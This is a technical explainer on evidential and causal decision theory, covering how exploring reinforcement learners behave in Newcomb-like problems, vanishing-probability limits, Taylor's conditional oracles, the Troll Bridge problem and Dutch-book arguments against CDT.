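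### Reinforcement learners in Newcomb-like problems

In reinforcement learning, a program improves its choices by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. A common method keeps a running estimate of the reward that follows each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. An epsilon-greedy learner takes that action with probability 1 − epsilon and otherwise picks one of the others at random. A softmax learner gives every action some probability, and more to those with higher estimates. A setting called the temperature controls how evenly it spreads the probability.

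*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies such learners in problems where rewards depend on the learner's policy as well as on its action. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The predictor knows the learner's probability p of one-boxing and puts 10 in the opaque box with probability p, but can't foresee the learner's random draw. One-boxing is worth 10p on average, and two-boxing is worth 10p + 5. The learner's average reward is 5 + 5p, so the learner does best by always taking one box.

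They prove that such a learner can't settle on that policy if its estimates for every action become accurate and it comes to choose almost entirely by those estimates. If it settles on any policy, that policy must be ratifiable, and in this problem only two-boxing is ratifiable. The result covers several standard learning rules, provided that the learner keeps trying every action and reduces its exploration towards zero.

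A learner whose estimates need to be accurate only for the actions it keeps taking may settle on any policy that always takes the same action, including one-boxing. If it begins by one-boxing and never tries anything else, it gets a reward of 10 every time. But if exploration makes it take both boxes 1% of the time, it finds that two-boxing yields 14.9 on average, compared with 9.9 for one-boxing. It therefore switches to two-boxing, and its average reward falls to 5.05. Each estimate was accurate when the learner made it, but switching policies changed the predictor's behavior.

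An agent that explores only a little can miss a better policy for the same reason. Bell and colleagues describe a coordination game in which an opponent draws its action from the agent's policy. Both players get 2 if they both choose *a*, 1 if they both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ. If the agent chooses *b* 99% of the time, it will value *b* at 0.99 and *a* at 0.02. It would have to choose *a* reliably to learn that doing so yields 2, because only then would its opponent reliably choose *a* too.

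*Predictable Exploration* considers having the agent explore in a pattern that others can predict, so that it learns what happens when it reliably takes an action. But if the agent can also predict the pattern, it knows which action it will take, and its expectations about the other actions may again be undefined or unreliable. The post also expresses doubt that the method gives the right results in games.

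Some learners never settle on a policy. In the version of Death in Damascus that Bell and colleagues use, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An epsilon-greedy learner always gives one action most of the probability, so it can't converge to this policy if it keeps exploring. A softmax learner can mix its actions more evenly. Bell and colleagues tested one on a modified problem, where meeting Death in Aleppo gave a reward of 5 instead of 0 and escaping still gave 10. The best policy is then to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. They ran at least 20,000 trials for each cooling rate they tested. The learner reliably found the best policy if its temperature fell slowly enough, so the amount of exploration did affect the outcome in this case.

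However, more exploration does not always make a learner settle. Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem in which softmax learners almost surely never settle, even though they try every action infinitely often. In another test, the learner played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copied its probabilities, and the penalty for losing was ten times the reward for winning. In five runs with epsilon fixed at 0.01, an epsilon-greedy learner kept switching between the three throws in increasingly long cycles. Bell and colleagues believe that it never settles, but have not proved it.

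When an agent explores can matter as well as how much it explores. Their analysis allows for a learner that tries some action mainly while its policy is far from the ones it usually follows. The learner may then stop taking an action that would have earned high reward under its usual policy.

Other work has found that reinforcement learners act as EDT recommends. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) tested a standard learning agent, with epsilon at 0.1, on versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. The agent learned the actions with the highest expected utility, which the paper contrasts with CDT's approach. Oesterheld's *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (2018) gives a short proof that choosing whatever has gone best in the past amounts to following EDT.

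The results differ partly because the problems differ. If the predictor foresees the action itself with some fixed accuracy, one-boxing earns more each time, and an ordinary learner will discover this. The results also differ because some learners estimate the value of whole policies instead of single actions. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, a learner that compared one-boxing 99% of the time with one-boxing 1% of the time would get average rewards of 9.95 and 5.05 and choose the first policy, even though it explores just as much as a learner that ends up two-boxing.

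The infra-Bayesian agent in Aryal and colleagues' study also evaluates whole policies. In their Newcomb test, the transparent box held $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. The agent one-boxed whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is the best policy with those payoffs. But it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start and didn't explore, so its success is no evidence about exploration.

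### Testing hypotheses without a fixed epsilon

Some accounts of rational learning reject fixed exploration. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) reports that epsilon-greedy learners are irrational under axioms Sunehag and Hutter proposed in 2015. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that must keep experimenting but has no minimum probability for each action.

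The agent faces a long series of decisions, with rewards between 0 and 1, and considers a list of hypotheses. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an action and promises a reward, and the agent estimates the reward it will get. The agent must satisfy two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must either accept the hypothesis's promises from some point on or test it again and again and find that the rewards fall further and further short of those promised.

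One can build such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much lose money and have to bid less. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance in each round. The allowance shrinks over time, but its total grows without limit, so even a hypothesis that has failed repeatedly can eventually afford another test.

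In the five-and-ten problem, suppose that one hypothesis recommends taking the $10 and predicts a reward of $10, rescaled to fit between 0 and 1. This prediction is always correct, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely many times. The agent's average winnings therefore approach $10, whereas an agent with epsilon fixed at 1% continues to average $9.95.

The agent also learns to decline matching pennies against an opponent who sees its move. Declining guarantees a reward of 1/4, while playing always yields 0. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the agent can easily identify an option that guarantees some reward, it will average at least that much in the long run, so it must come to decline almost every time. A hypothesis that promises 1/2 for showing heads loses its whole bid each time it wins the auction. In one of their examples, the first hypothesis on the list receives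 an allowance of 1/n in round n, or about 14.4 over a million rounds. It has to bid more than 1/4 to beat a rival that bids 1/4 for declining, so it can win fewer than 60 times. A fixed epsilon of 1% would make the agent show heads about 10,000 times over the same period.

The same theorem implies that the agent learns to one-box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor is reliable enough for one-boxing to guarantee the larger reward. Oesterheld and colleagues say that their agents generally choose what EDT recommends in such problems, although the agents don't calculate conditional expectations. Their theory is less definite about games. Two of these agents can learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, but the criterion also allows them to learn many other patterns of play.

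Oesterheld and colleagues accept that artificial agents can nearly always randomise in a way that their surroundings can't predict, but they object to requiring it because a theory of choice should assume as little as possible about the problem. They also object to minimising regret, the usual aim of randomised learners. In this setting, regret is the difference between the reward the agent gets and the reward the best single action would have given, with the agent's policy held fixed.

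In one version of Newcomb's problem, a learner that minimises regret ends up with the lowest reward available. If p is the probability that the agent one-boxes, one-boxing is worth 1/4 + p/2, and two-boxing is worth p/4 more. An agent that always one-boxes earns 3/4 but has a regret of 1/4, because two-boxing would have earned 1. An agent that always two-boxes earns only 1/4 but has no regret, because one-boxing would also have earned 1/4.

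Random testing avoids a bias that a fixed schedule can produce. Suppose the agent may choose any number from a list and receives that number as its reward. One hypothesis always picks the largest number. Another picks the smallest number above 1/2, or the largest if none is above 1/2. If the agent happens to test the first hypothesis mainly on lists of small numbers, that hypothesis will seem worse, although it never does worse on the same list. Oesterheld and colleagues note that for every deterministic testing schedule, some series of problems produces such a bias. Testing at random would remove it, as in a medical trial. Their agent instead avoids it by comparing each hypothesis's rewards with what that hypothesis promised, not with the rewards of other hypotheses, so a hypothesis that promises little on a list of small numbers is not penalized for earning little.

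This method does not protect the agent against traps. A hypothesis that recommends opening the scary door and predicts a reward of 1 will outbid the others once it has saved enough of its allowance. The agent then has to open the door to find out whether the prediction is correct.

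## Letting the forced probability shrink to zero

A fixed epsilon makes an agent take bad actions some of the time, and which theory looks better can depend on its size. One way to avoid both problems is to calculate the value of an unused action for smaller and smaller epsilons and use the limit those values approach. In the five-and-ten problem, edt($10) is 10 for every positive epsilon, so the limit is also 10. An agent that was certain to take the $5 can then see that the $10 is better, without having to take the worse bill one time in a hundred.

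Taking the limit fills in missing values but doesn't correct misleading ones. In the cosmic-ray problem where the right path is worth 10, edt(right) approaches −990 as epsilon shrinks, so an agent that favours left still doesn't take the better path.

### Conditional probability without division

The philosopher Karl Popper avoided dividing by zero in another way, by treating conditional probability as basic. His axioms relate conditional probabilities to one another, mainly through a multiplication rule:

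P(A and B | C) = P(A | B and C) × P(B | C)

If P(B | C) is zero, both sides are zero whatever P(A | B and C) is. The axioms therefore let an unused action have a value, but they don't determine it. Pruss (2015), in *Mixing and matching conditional probabilities*, points out that one can combine the probabilities conditional on ordinary events from one Popper function with those conditional on zero-probability events from another. An agent that is certain to take the $5 could thus consistently believe that taking the $10 would yield nothing. Its edt($10) would then be 0, so it would keep taking the $5.

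Popper's approach and the limit approach are closely related. *Conditional Probability Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (Merotto and Wolitzky, 2026) uses a 1986 result by the economist Roger Myerson. When there are finitely many outcomes, a full set of conditional probabilities obeys rules like Popper's exactly when it is the limit of ordinary conditional probabilities from distributions that give every outcome a positive probability. The false belief about the $10 is also a limit of this kind. Suppose "takes the $10 and gets nothing" has probability epsilon, and "takes the $10 and gets $10" has probability epsilon squared. As epsilon shrinks to zero, the probability of getting nothing given that the agent takes the $10 approaches 1. Ruling this out requires varying only the agent's action and keeping the payoff table fixed, as forced exploration does.

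A third approach uses infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2016), in *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, defend a theory that gives every possible event a probability above zero. If the agent takes the $10 with infinitesimal probability δ, the probability that it takes the $10 and gets $10 is also δ, so the ratio of the two is 1. A separate work with the same title describes how to build new numbers out of sequences of old ones. An infinitesimal can stand for a sequence of epsilons that falls to zero, and its square for a sequence that falls faster.

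Game theorists have used limits like these since 1975, when Reinhard Selten introduced trembling-hand perfect equilibrium. Fudenberg and He (2017), in *Player-Compatible Learning and Player-Compatible Equilibrium*, define it as a limit. Players use every strategy with positive probability, but use each strategy that isn't a best reply with probability below epsilon. The equilibrium is what their behaviour approaches as epsilon falls to zero.

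For example, suppose two players each choose left or right, and both get 1 if both choose left and 0 otherwise. Both choosing right is a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can gain by switching alone. But if each player might choose left by mistake, left is the better choice for the other, however rare the mistakes are. Selten's test therefore rejects this equilibrium. The agent that always takes the $5 fails for much the same reason, since its choice makes sense only if the chance of taking the $10 is exactly zero.

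### Taylor's conditional oracles

Jessica Taylor's *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* applies this idea to agents that have to reason about themselves. An EDT agent that works out every possible world in full has to include its own reasoning in each one. That reasoning works out further worlds that also contain the agent, without end. CDT can avoid this regress, at least where there are no predictors, because an intervention overrides the agent's output, so there is no need to calculate it.

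Taylor breaks the regress with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about a finite set of programs. Each program always halts and outputs 0 or 1, and it may use random numbers or consult the oracle. A question names four programs, m₁, n₁, m₂ and n₂, and asks which of these is larger:

P(m₁ = 1 | n₁ = 1) or P(m₂ = 1 | n₂ = 1)

The oracle answers 1 if the left-hand probability is larger and 0 if the right-hand one is. To avoid division, Taylor cross-multiplies and compares P(m₁ = 1 and n₁ = 1) × P(n₂ = 1) with P(m₂ = 1 and n₂ = 1) × P(n₁ = 1). If either condition has probability zero, both products are zero, and the oracle may give any answer.

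The agent is one of the programs. In a problem where it either wins or loses, it queries the oracle about whether winning is more likely given one action or the other, and takes the action the oracle returns. The oracle's answers affect the agent's action, and that action affects which answers are right. Taylor therefore looks for a probability distribution over oracles that is correct about the world in which it supplies the answers.

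Simple self-consistency isn't enough. If every oracle in the distribution leads the agent to take the $5, any answer about the $10 counts as correct, including the answer that made the agent avoid it.

Taylor's stricter condition uses fully mixed distributions, which give every possible oracle a positive probability. She considers a sequence of these distributions that approaches some distribution Q and, for each member of the sequence, a distribution of oracles that answers correctly about it. If those answers also approach a limit, Taylor accepts that limit as a set of answers about Q, along with mixtures of such limits. Q is reflective if it is an acceptable set of answers about itself. A reply to *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* describes the oracle as always right, but also a limit of oracles that are slightly wrong.

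Taylor proves that every such set of programs has at least one reflective distribution. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to rules that allow more than one output.

In Taylor's version of the five-and-ten problem, the agent wins if it takes the $10 and loses if it takes the $5. Some possible oracles would make it take the $10 and others the $5, so both actions have positive probability under a fully mixed distribution. The chance of winning is 1 given the $10 and 0 given the $5, so correct answers about that distribution must favour the $10. The same is true of any limit of such answers and any mixture of limits. Every reflective distribution therefore makes the agent take the $10 with certainty, even though the agent never explores.

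A reflective distribution is guaranteed to exist only because there are limits to what programs can find out. If an oracle could detect whether a probability was exactly zero, a program could use it to take an action only when its probability of doing so was zero, and the oracle would contradict itself. A conditional oracle can't reliably detect exact ties, because it may answer either way when two probabilities are equal. The same limit rules out the predictor described earlier, which moves the money as soon as the probability of choosing red reaches one half.

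Demski took Taylor's result to show that the five-and-ten problem and the scary door are different kinds of problem, because reasoning alone can solve the first but not the second. When epsilon shrinks to zero, an agent no longer has to explore to define an action's value, but it still has to explore to learn that value.

### Threats that never happen

The oracle can give poor results when several decisions interact. A comment on *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* describes a problem with two agents, here called Ann and Ben, who want the same outcome. Ann can end the game with a payoff of 0 or pass control to Ben, who then chooses between payoffs of 1/2 and 1. Ben should choose 1, but a reflective distribution can make him choose 1/2.

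Suppose that in the approximating distributions, Ann usually passes and Ben usually chooses 1/2. The probability that Ann ends the game and Ben would have chosen 1 is epsilon, while the probability that Ann passes and Ben chooses 1 is only epsilon squared. Given that Ben chooses 1, Ann has almost certainly ended the game, so Ben values that choice at nearly 0 and prefers 1/2. In the limit Ann never ends the game, but the possibility that she might have still deters Ben from choosing 1, as a threat would.

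The comment suggests that an oracle with more than two possible answers could solve this if Ann and Ben were just parts of a single three-way choice. The problem would remain serious for sequential decisions and for teams. The construction gives every action a value, but it allows agents to behave absurdly in the very rare cases that determine that value.

Two agents who share an oracle can also reach different outcomes in a prisoner's dilemma. If both nearly always stay silent, and whenever one confesses the other does too, then with the payoffs used earlier, confessing is worth 1 and silence is worth 3, so both stay silent. If instead both nearly always confess and their rare silences are independent, silence is worth almost 0 and confessing about 1, so both confess. Either outcome can persist as the probability of the rare actions shrinks to zero, because those actions are correlated in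 the first case and independent in the second.

### How the noise changes the limit

Even a single agent can get different limits from different kinds of noise. Suppose an agent can press a button or do nothing, and there is a 50% chance that its arm has a hidden fault. Doing nothing is worth 0, and pressing the button is worth −6 if the arm is faulty and 10 if it is sound. The agent has settled on doing nothing, so it presses the button only when its arm slips.

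If a faulty arm slips with probability epsilon and a sound arm with probability epsilon squared, then

P(fault | press) = epsilon / (epsilon + epsilon²) = 1 / (1 + epsilon)

which approaches 1 as epsilon shrinks. If both arms slip with probability epsilon, the chance of a fault stays at 1/2.

| Chance that a faulty arm slips | Chance that a sound arm slips | Limiting chance of a fault, given a press | EDT's value for pressing |
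|---|---|---|---|
| epsilon | epsilon | 1/2 | 2 |
| 3 × epsilon | epsilon | 3/4 | −2 |
| epsilon | epsilon² | 1 | −6 |
| epsilon² | epsilon | 0 | 10 |

In every row the agent almost never presses the button, and in the limit it never does. CDT values pressing at 2 throughout, because pressing doesn't cause the fault. An EDT agent that uses the second or third row will keep doing nothing, although a policy of always pressing would earn 2 on average. Anyone who takes epsilon to zero therefore also has to say whether the slips depend on anything else that matters, and how quickly each kind of slip becomes rare.

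Game theorists have long disagreed about what to assume here. In sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982, players attribute unexpected moves to independent trembles. Merotto and Wolitzky consider this too restrictive for some games, giving the example of three firms deciding whether to invest. A firm earns the number of firms investing minus 3/2 if it invests, and 0 if it doesn't. Firms A and B choose at the same time, and firm C sees only B's choice before choosing. In equilibrium, all three invest.

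Suppose C sees that B has not invested. If trembles are independent, C still believes that A invested, so C expects to earn 2 − 3/2 = 1/2 by investing. But C might suspect that some shock has hit both A and B. If C thinks the probability that A invested is below 50%, investing has a negative expected payoff and C should stay out.

Merotto and Wolitzky's own equilibrium concept allows C to hold either belief. Players must choose well given their beliefs, and those beliefs must fit a single system of conditional probabilities, but trembles may be correlated. Merotto and Wolitzky show that one can describe the permitted beliefs by giving each point in the game a rank and a probability. The ranks act as powers of epsilon, so a player who reaches an unexpected point considers only the explanations with the lowest rank. In the button example, the agent considers both kinds of arm possible if their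 slips have equal rank, but is certain the arm is faulty if slips by a sound arm have a higher rank.

Other concepts fall between these two. In 1991, Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole proposed a condition called "no signaling what you don't know", which prevents a player from treating someone's tremble as evidence about facts that neither of them knows. Neither B nor C knows what A did, so C can't treat B's failure to invest as evidence about A. Pierpaolo Battigalli's strategic independence condition also rules out correlations with facts that only the observing player knows.

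Another approach restricts the sizes of trembles. In Myerson's proper equilibrium, a mistake that loses more payoff becomes infinitely less likely than one that loses less. Fudenberg and He interpret trembles as deliberate experiments and argue that players who have more to gain from a strategy will try it more often. In one of their games, players give up some payoff to form links with others, and those who give up less experiment more with linking.

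A random draw that is independent of the agent's situation removes the ambiguity for a single decision. If the agent presses the button with probability epsilon whether or not its arm is faulty, then

P(fault | press) = (1/2 × epsilon) / (1/2 × epsilon + 1/2 × epsilon) = 1/2

Epsilon cancels, so its size and the speed at which it shrinks make no difference. But this kind of noise has the independence that implementability requires, so choosing it to fill the gap in EDT already guarantees that the two theories will agree. With several agents or decisions, the random draws must also be independent of each other, or cases like Ann and Ben's can arise again.

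### Whether CDT should face the same test

Demski used limits in 2018 to extend the agreement theorem to agents that don't explore. If the theorem's other assumptions hold for every positive epsilon, then edt(a) = cdt(a) for each of those values, and the two have the same limit as epsilon goes to zero. This answers the complaint that the theorem applies only to agents forced to make mistakes.

CDT's supporters, however, don't need the limit to fill a gap in their theory. Demski considers arguing that CDT agents should also be limits of CDT agents restricted to mixed strategies, as players are in Selten's theory, but admits that this argument would be persuasive only if someone gave a reason for the requirement.

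One possible reason, from Selten's theory, is that a good choice should remain good if there is a tiny chance of a slip. This could justify rejecting some choices that CDT permits, such as both players choosing right in the earlier game, but it doesn't justify replacing causal expectations with evidential ones. A CDT agent that allows for slips still calculates what each action would cause, and if its beliefs change smoothly as epsilon shrinks to zero, the value it gives each action approaches the value it would have given without slips.

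The two limits can also differ when implementability fails. In XOR blackmail, for an agent that favours refusing, edt(pay) stays at −$1,000 as epsilon shrinks, while cdt(pay) approaches −$1,001,000.

### Transparent boxes and a perfect predictor

In some problems an action's probability is zero for every epsilon, so there is nothing to take the limit of. Demski realized this from a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The small box contains $100. A perfect predictor simulates the agent facing a large box with $1,000 in it. If the simulated agent takes only the large box, the predictor fills the large box for the real agent. If it takes both, the real agent finds the large box empty.

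Suppose the agent one-boxes when it sees a full box, except that it explores with probability epsilon. The predictor foresees the exploration too. The probability that a real agent sees the full box and takes only that box is 1 − epsilon, and the probability that it sees the full box and takes both is zero. So

P(two-box | full box) = 0 / (1 − epsilon) = 0

for every epsilon below 1. An agent that sees the full box and trusts the set-up must be certain that it will one-box. (Demski's text says at one point that one-boxing has probability zero, but the set-up rules out two-boxing, and Demski's later discussion of the same problem assumes this.) EDT then has no value for taking both boxes, and neither exploration nor its limit can supply one.

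The epsilon-chicken rule makes things worse because it requires an agent that is certain it will one-box to take both boxes. The simulated agent follows the rule too, so the predictor leaves the large box empty and the real agent gets $100 instead of $1,000. Demski had expected an ordinary EDT or CDT agent to two-box in this problem, but called this a very strange reason to do so.

A real agent also can't learn from experience what would happen if it saw a full box and took both, because it never does. An agent that uses a logical inductor can therefore believe anything about that case. If a rich enough trader bets that two-boxing would be catastrophic, the agent one-boxes and never discovers otherwise. If the trader bets that two-boxing would be wonderful, the agent is disposed to two-box, so it sees a full box only in rounds when exploration is going to make it one-box.

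One could add noise by giving the predictor a tiny chance of error. However small that chance is, an agent that sees that the large box is full then values taking both boxes at $1,100 and taking the large box alone at $1,000. EDT and CDT would agree on two-boxing, but the agent would rarely find the large box full.

Demski preferred to let the agent doubt whether it is the real agent. Suppose it expects to one-box, gives itself a 50% chance of being the simulated agent, and cares only about the real agent's money. If it is simulated and takes both boxes, the real agent will find the large box empty and get $100. If it is real and takes both, it gets $1,100. CDT therefore values two-boxing at 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $1,100 = $600 and one-boxing at $1,000. EDT values two-boxing at only $100, because taking both boxes when the large one is full would show that the agent is simulated. Both theories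 recommend one-boxing, and exploration by the simulated agent is enough to define EDT's value for two-boxing.

This solution led Demski in 2019 to give up the view that rational choice could be understood through the agreement theorem. The theorem's Bayes net treats whatever the agent has observed as certain, so the agent cannot doubt whether it is in a simulation. If such doubt is reasonable in this problem, Demski saw no good reason to exclude it from problems where every action has positive probability. In those problems, the doubt can lead an agent to follow the policy it would have chosen before observing anything, which the theorem's agents often fail to do.

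Demski then proposed that CDT and EDT would both match the best policy chosen in advance, if each used a suitable rule for dividing its credence among the agent's copies. This claim was too strong, as the case of a forgetful driver who passes two identical-looking exits shows. Leaving at exit 1 is worth 1, leaving at exit 2 is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. A CDT driver who expects always to leave is sure that this is exit 1. Driving on would only lead to leaving at exit 2, for a payoff of 0, so the driver leaves. Always leaving is therefore stable for CDT, but it earns half as much as the best policy. Demski accepted the correction and later stopped endorsing this line of work, but still accepted most of the observations behind it.

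### Troll Bridge

An action's evidential value can also be well defined but depend entirely on a case that never occurs. *Troll Bridge*, a post by Demski based mainly on results by Sam Eisenstat, describes an agent that can cross a bridge or stay put. Staying is worth 0 and crossing safely is worth 10, but if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", a troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10. The main version of the problem, unlike the earlier one, needs no random exploration.

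The agent assigns probability 1 to whatever it can prove and 0 to whatever it can refute. It follows a chicken rule, so if it assigns probability 0 to crossing, it crosses. If it assigns probability 0 to staying, it stays. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher evidential expectation, and stays if the two are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. If the agent's logic is consistent, it never crosses for that reason, so any crossing would be safe.

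The agent nevertheless refuses to cross. It reasons as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing leads to −10.
2. Suppose the agent crosses anyway. It can't have crossed because crossing looked better, since it would have valued crossing at −10 and staying at 0. It must have crossed because of the chicken rule.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
4. So if there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10.

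Löb's theorem, which also caused trouble for the proof-searching agent in the five-and-ten problem, now lets the agent prove outright that crossing leads to −10. The agent therefore doesn't cross and gets 0.

The argument still works if the explosion lowers the agent's utility by only 0.000001, and no matter how confident the agent is that its logic is consistent. The agent therefore isn't weighing a small risk against a large gain. An EDT agent judges crossing by what would be true if it crossed, and it has proved that it would cross only if its reasoning had broken down. Demski compares this to a medical case like the kitten and the parasite, in which an action is evidence that something is wrong with the agent but doesn't cause it.

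One reader replied that the reasoning seems sane, because an agent that could cross only if its logic were inconsistent has good reason not to cross. Demski answered with a chess analogy: a player has to work out what a surprising move would lead to before deciding that only a bad player would make it. Otherwise the player might reject a winning queen sacrifice because anyone who gives up a queen will probably go on to blunder.

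Forced random exploration doesn't solve the problem if the troll punishes exploration too. An agent based on a logical inductor may cross for a long time, earning 10 each time, and then find the proof and stop. A simple reinforcement learner that doesn't reason about proofs can do better if it starts out expecting crossing to be good, because it then crosses deliberately and keeps getting 10.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski argues that the problem favours a kind of CDT. The post uses "CDT" for any theory in which the agent's expectations about what would happen if it acted are separate from its conditional probabilities, even if those expectations don't concern physical causes. Suppose such an agent values crossing at 10. In step 2, the imagined proof lowers the evidential expectation to −10 but can leave the causal expectation at 10. The agent may then have crossed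 because crossing looked better, so the troll doesn't blow up the bridge. Step 3 fails, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Since there is no proof that crossing is bad, the evidential expectation can be 10 as well.

The two expectations therefore match in the agent's actual situation but differ under a false supposition. Demski wants them to match because of a separate argument about bets, but thinks an agent shouldn't calculate one from the other. A troll could blow up the bridge whenever the two expectations differ, even under a supposition. Demski replies that such a troll would punish every agent that doesn't decide as EDT does. Since EDT agents don't cross either, no agent could cross safely, and refusing would no longer be a mistake.

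This example shows that a suitable set of expectations is possible, but not how an agent would come to have them. The causal and evidential values just happen to be equal. Demski wants a rule that brings these values together as the agent learns, without forcing them to agree under every supposition. According to the 2021 post, no one had yet constructed such a rule.

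## Bets that exploit a gap between the two expectations

Demski argues that an agent whose causal and evidential expectations differ can put two prices on the same contract. Someone could sell it the contract at the higher price and buy it back at the lower one. If the agent ends up poorer whatever happens, these trades are a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts one at a time but that together guarantee a loss.

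A CDT agent can put two prices on an action because it values the action differently before and during the choice. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, explains that CDT treats an action the agent may take later like any other event and values it with conditional probabilities. CDT uses causal expectations only for the options the agent is choosing between now.

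### From Death in Damascus to a general recipe

Demski's first version, from 2019, uses Death in Damascus, with the agent choosing by a random draw whose result Death foresees. If travel costs nothing, a CDT agent stays or flees with equal probability and gives himself a 50% chance of surviving in either city. While he is choosing, a bookmaker offers him a side bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if he survives. He values it at 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 and accepts. Once he has acted, but before he observes anything else, the bookmaker offers him 0.5 if he promises to pay the bookmaker 3 if he survives. He now knows which city he has chosen, so he is sure that Death will be there, and he accepts again. The two payments of 3 cancel out, so he loses 0.5 whether or not he survives.

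He takes the first bet even if he foresees this. The bookmaker will make the second offer either way, so refusing the first bet wouldn't change what happens later, and the causal expectation of taking it is still positive. An EDT agent would refuse the first offer, accept the second and gain 0.5.

In 2020 Demski replaced this example with a general method for any action a that has positive probability and for which edt(a) and cdt(a) differ. The bookmaker uses a contract, B, which is void unless the agent takes a. Let U be the agent's utility from the original problem, excluding the bets. If the agent takes a, B pays cdt(a) − U when cdt(a) > edt(a), and U − cdt(a) when edt(a) > cdt(a).

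1. Before the decision, the bookmaker offers B for a price of 2d. The agent expects U to equal edt(a) if it takes a, so it values B at P(a) × |cdt(a) − edt(a)|. It buys B if 2d is less than this.
2. During the decision, the bookmaker offers to buy B back for d. The agent now expects U to equal cdt(a) if it takes a, so B is worth nothing alongside that action. B is void alongside every other action. Selling therefore looks better by d whatever the agent does.
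3. The agent sells. It has paid 2d and received d, so it has lost d for certain.

Take an agent that knows it favours two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, with epsilon at 0.01 and a predictor that foresees its draw. Its expectations for one-boxing are again edt(one-box) = $1,000,000 and cdt(one-box) = $10,000. B pays U − $10,000 if the agent takes one box, which is $990,000 if the million is there and a loss of $10,000 if it isn't. Beforehand, the agent values B at 0.01 × $990,000 = $9,900, so it will gladly pay $2,000. During the decision, it gives the million a probability of only 0.01, so B is worth 0.01 × $990,000 − 0.99 × $10,000 = 0. CDT then values its four options as follows, leaving out the $2,000 already spent:

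| Action | Keep B | Sell B for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| Take both boxes | $11,000 | $12,000 |

The agent takes both boxes and sells, and has lost $1,000 on the two trades.

Demski concludes from this that the two expectations should agree, not that EDT is preferable. A CDT agent could meet that requirement by changing its causal expectations.

### When the action is very unlikely

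The exploration constraint keeps B's value above zero, and that value depends mostly on epsilon. With epsilon at 0.0001, cdt(one-box) falls to $100 and the gap between the expectations grows slightly, to $999,900. But the agent takes one box so rarely that B is worth only about $100, and the bookmaker can extract less than $50.

By the usual standard, any sure loss, however small, is a failure of rationality. Demski is less strict about agents with limited computing power, which can't avoid every such loss and should mainly avoid losing without limit. For these agents, a gap between the expectations becomes more tolerable as the action becomes rarer. If the agent one-boxes with probability 1/n in round n, the total value of the contracts still grows without limit, and Demski suspects the argument would still apply. With probability 1/n², the total stays below about $1.65 million.

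At probability zero, the agent won't pay anything for B. Demski considers using Taylor's conditional oracles to supply a value for edt(a) and reversing the trades, so that the bookmaker pays the agent to accept a contract and then charges it to cancel. Suppose the agent is certain to two-box, and the contract pays U − $500,000 if it takes one box. The agent takes $1 to accept the contract, since it expects the contract to be void. During the decision, it is sure the opaque box is empty, so if it were to take one box, it would rather pay $2 to cancel the contract than keep it. But it can take both boxes and keep the $1.

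Demski still thinks it counts against CDT that it prefers one-boxing with the bet cancelled to one-boxing with the bet in place. A causal decision theorist can disagree, since paying $2 to avoid losing $500,000 is sensible if the box is empty. The objection is therefore persuasive only to someone who already thinks the evidential expectation is the right one.

### Who decides whether to keep the contract

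Alex Mennen objected that the argument fails if the small probabilities come from a random override. The offer to buy B back gives the agent four actions instead of two, and the agent chooses to take both boxes and sell B. On the rare occasions when it takes one box, the override selected that action and may also have selected keeping B. The agent itself therefore sells B only when B was worthless anyway.

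Suppose the override gives each of the other three actions a probability of 0.5%, so that the chance of one-boxing is still 1%. The agent pays $2,000 for B and gets $1,000 back 99% of the time. It also collects $990,000 in the 0.5% of cases where it takes one box and keeps B. On average, it gains 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.005 × $990,000 − $2,000 = $3,940 from the trades.

Mennen adds that the loss doesn't return if the agent can decide what to do with B whenever exploration makes it take one box. The $10,000 figure for cdt(one-box) is the value of taking one box on purpose, but the agent must now plan for doing so by accident. Since this predictor foresees such accidents, the million will be there and the agent should keep B.

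Mennen also considers an agent that is unsure what it will do only because it expects to learn something first. Its expectations may change before it acts, so the contract has to specify which ones it uses. If B uses the earlier expectations, the agent may no longer want to sell. If B uses the later ones, the agent won't buy it, because B would pay only if the agent took an action it considered inferior at the time.

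Demski replied that CDT, as a standard for judging choices, must also advise agents that explore. An exploring agent may keep B by luck, but CDT still ranks selling B above keeping it for every action, so it recommends a sure loss.

This reply shifts the argument from what CDT agents lose to how CDT ranks an action they take only by accident. The ranking also depends on when the agent decides about B. If it decides after the draw has selected one-boxing, CDT treats the million as certain and recommends keeping B. If it makes a single decision about B for every result of the draw, CDT values B at $9,900 and again recommends keeping it. The loss arises only if the agent compares whole actions, each with its own sale of B, before it knows the result of the draw. Agents in the agreement theorem compare actions this way, but the exploration constraint doesn't require it.

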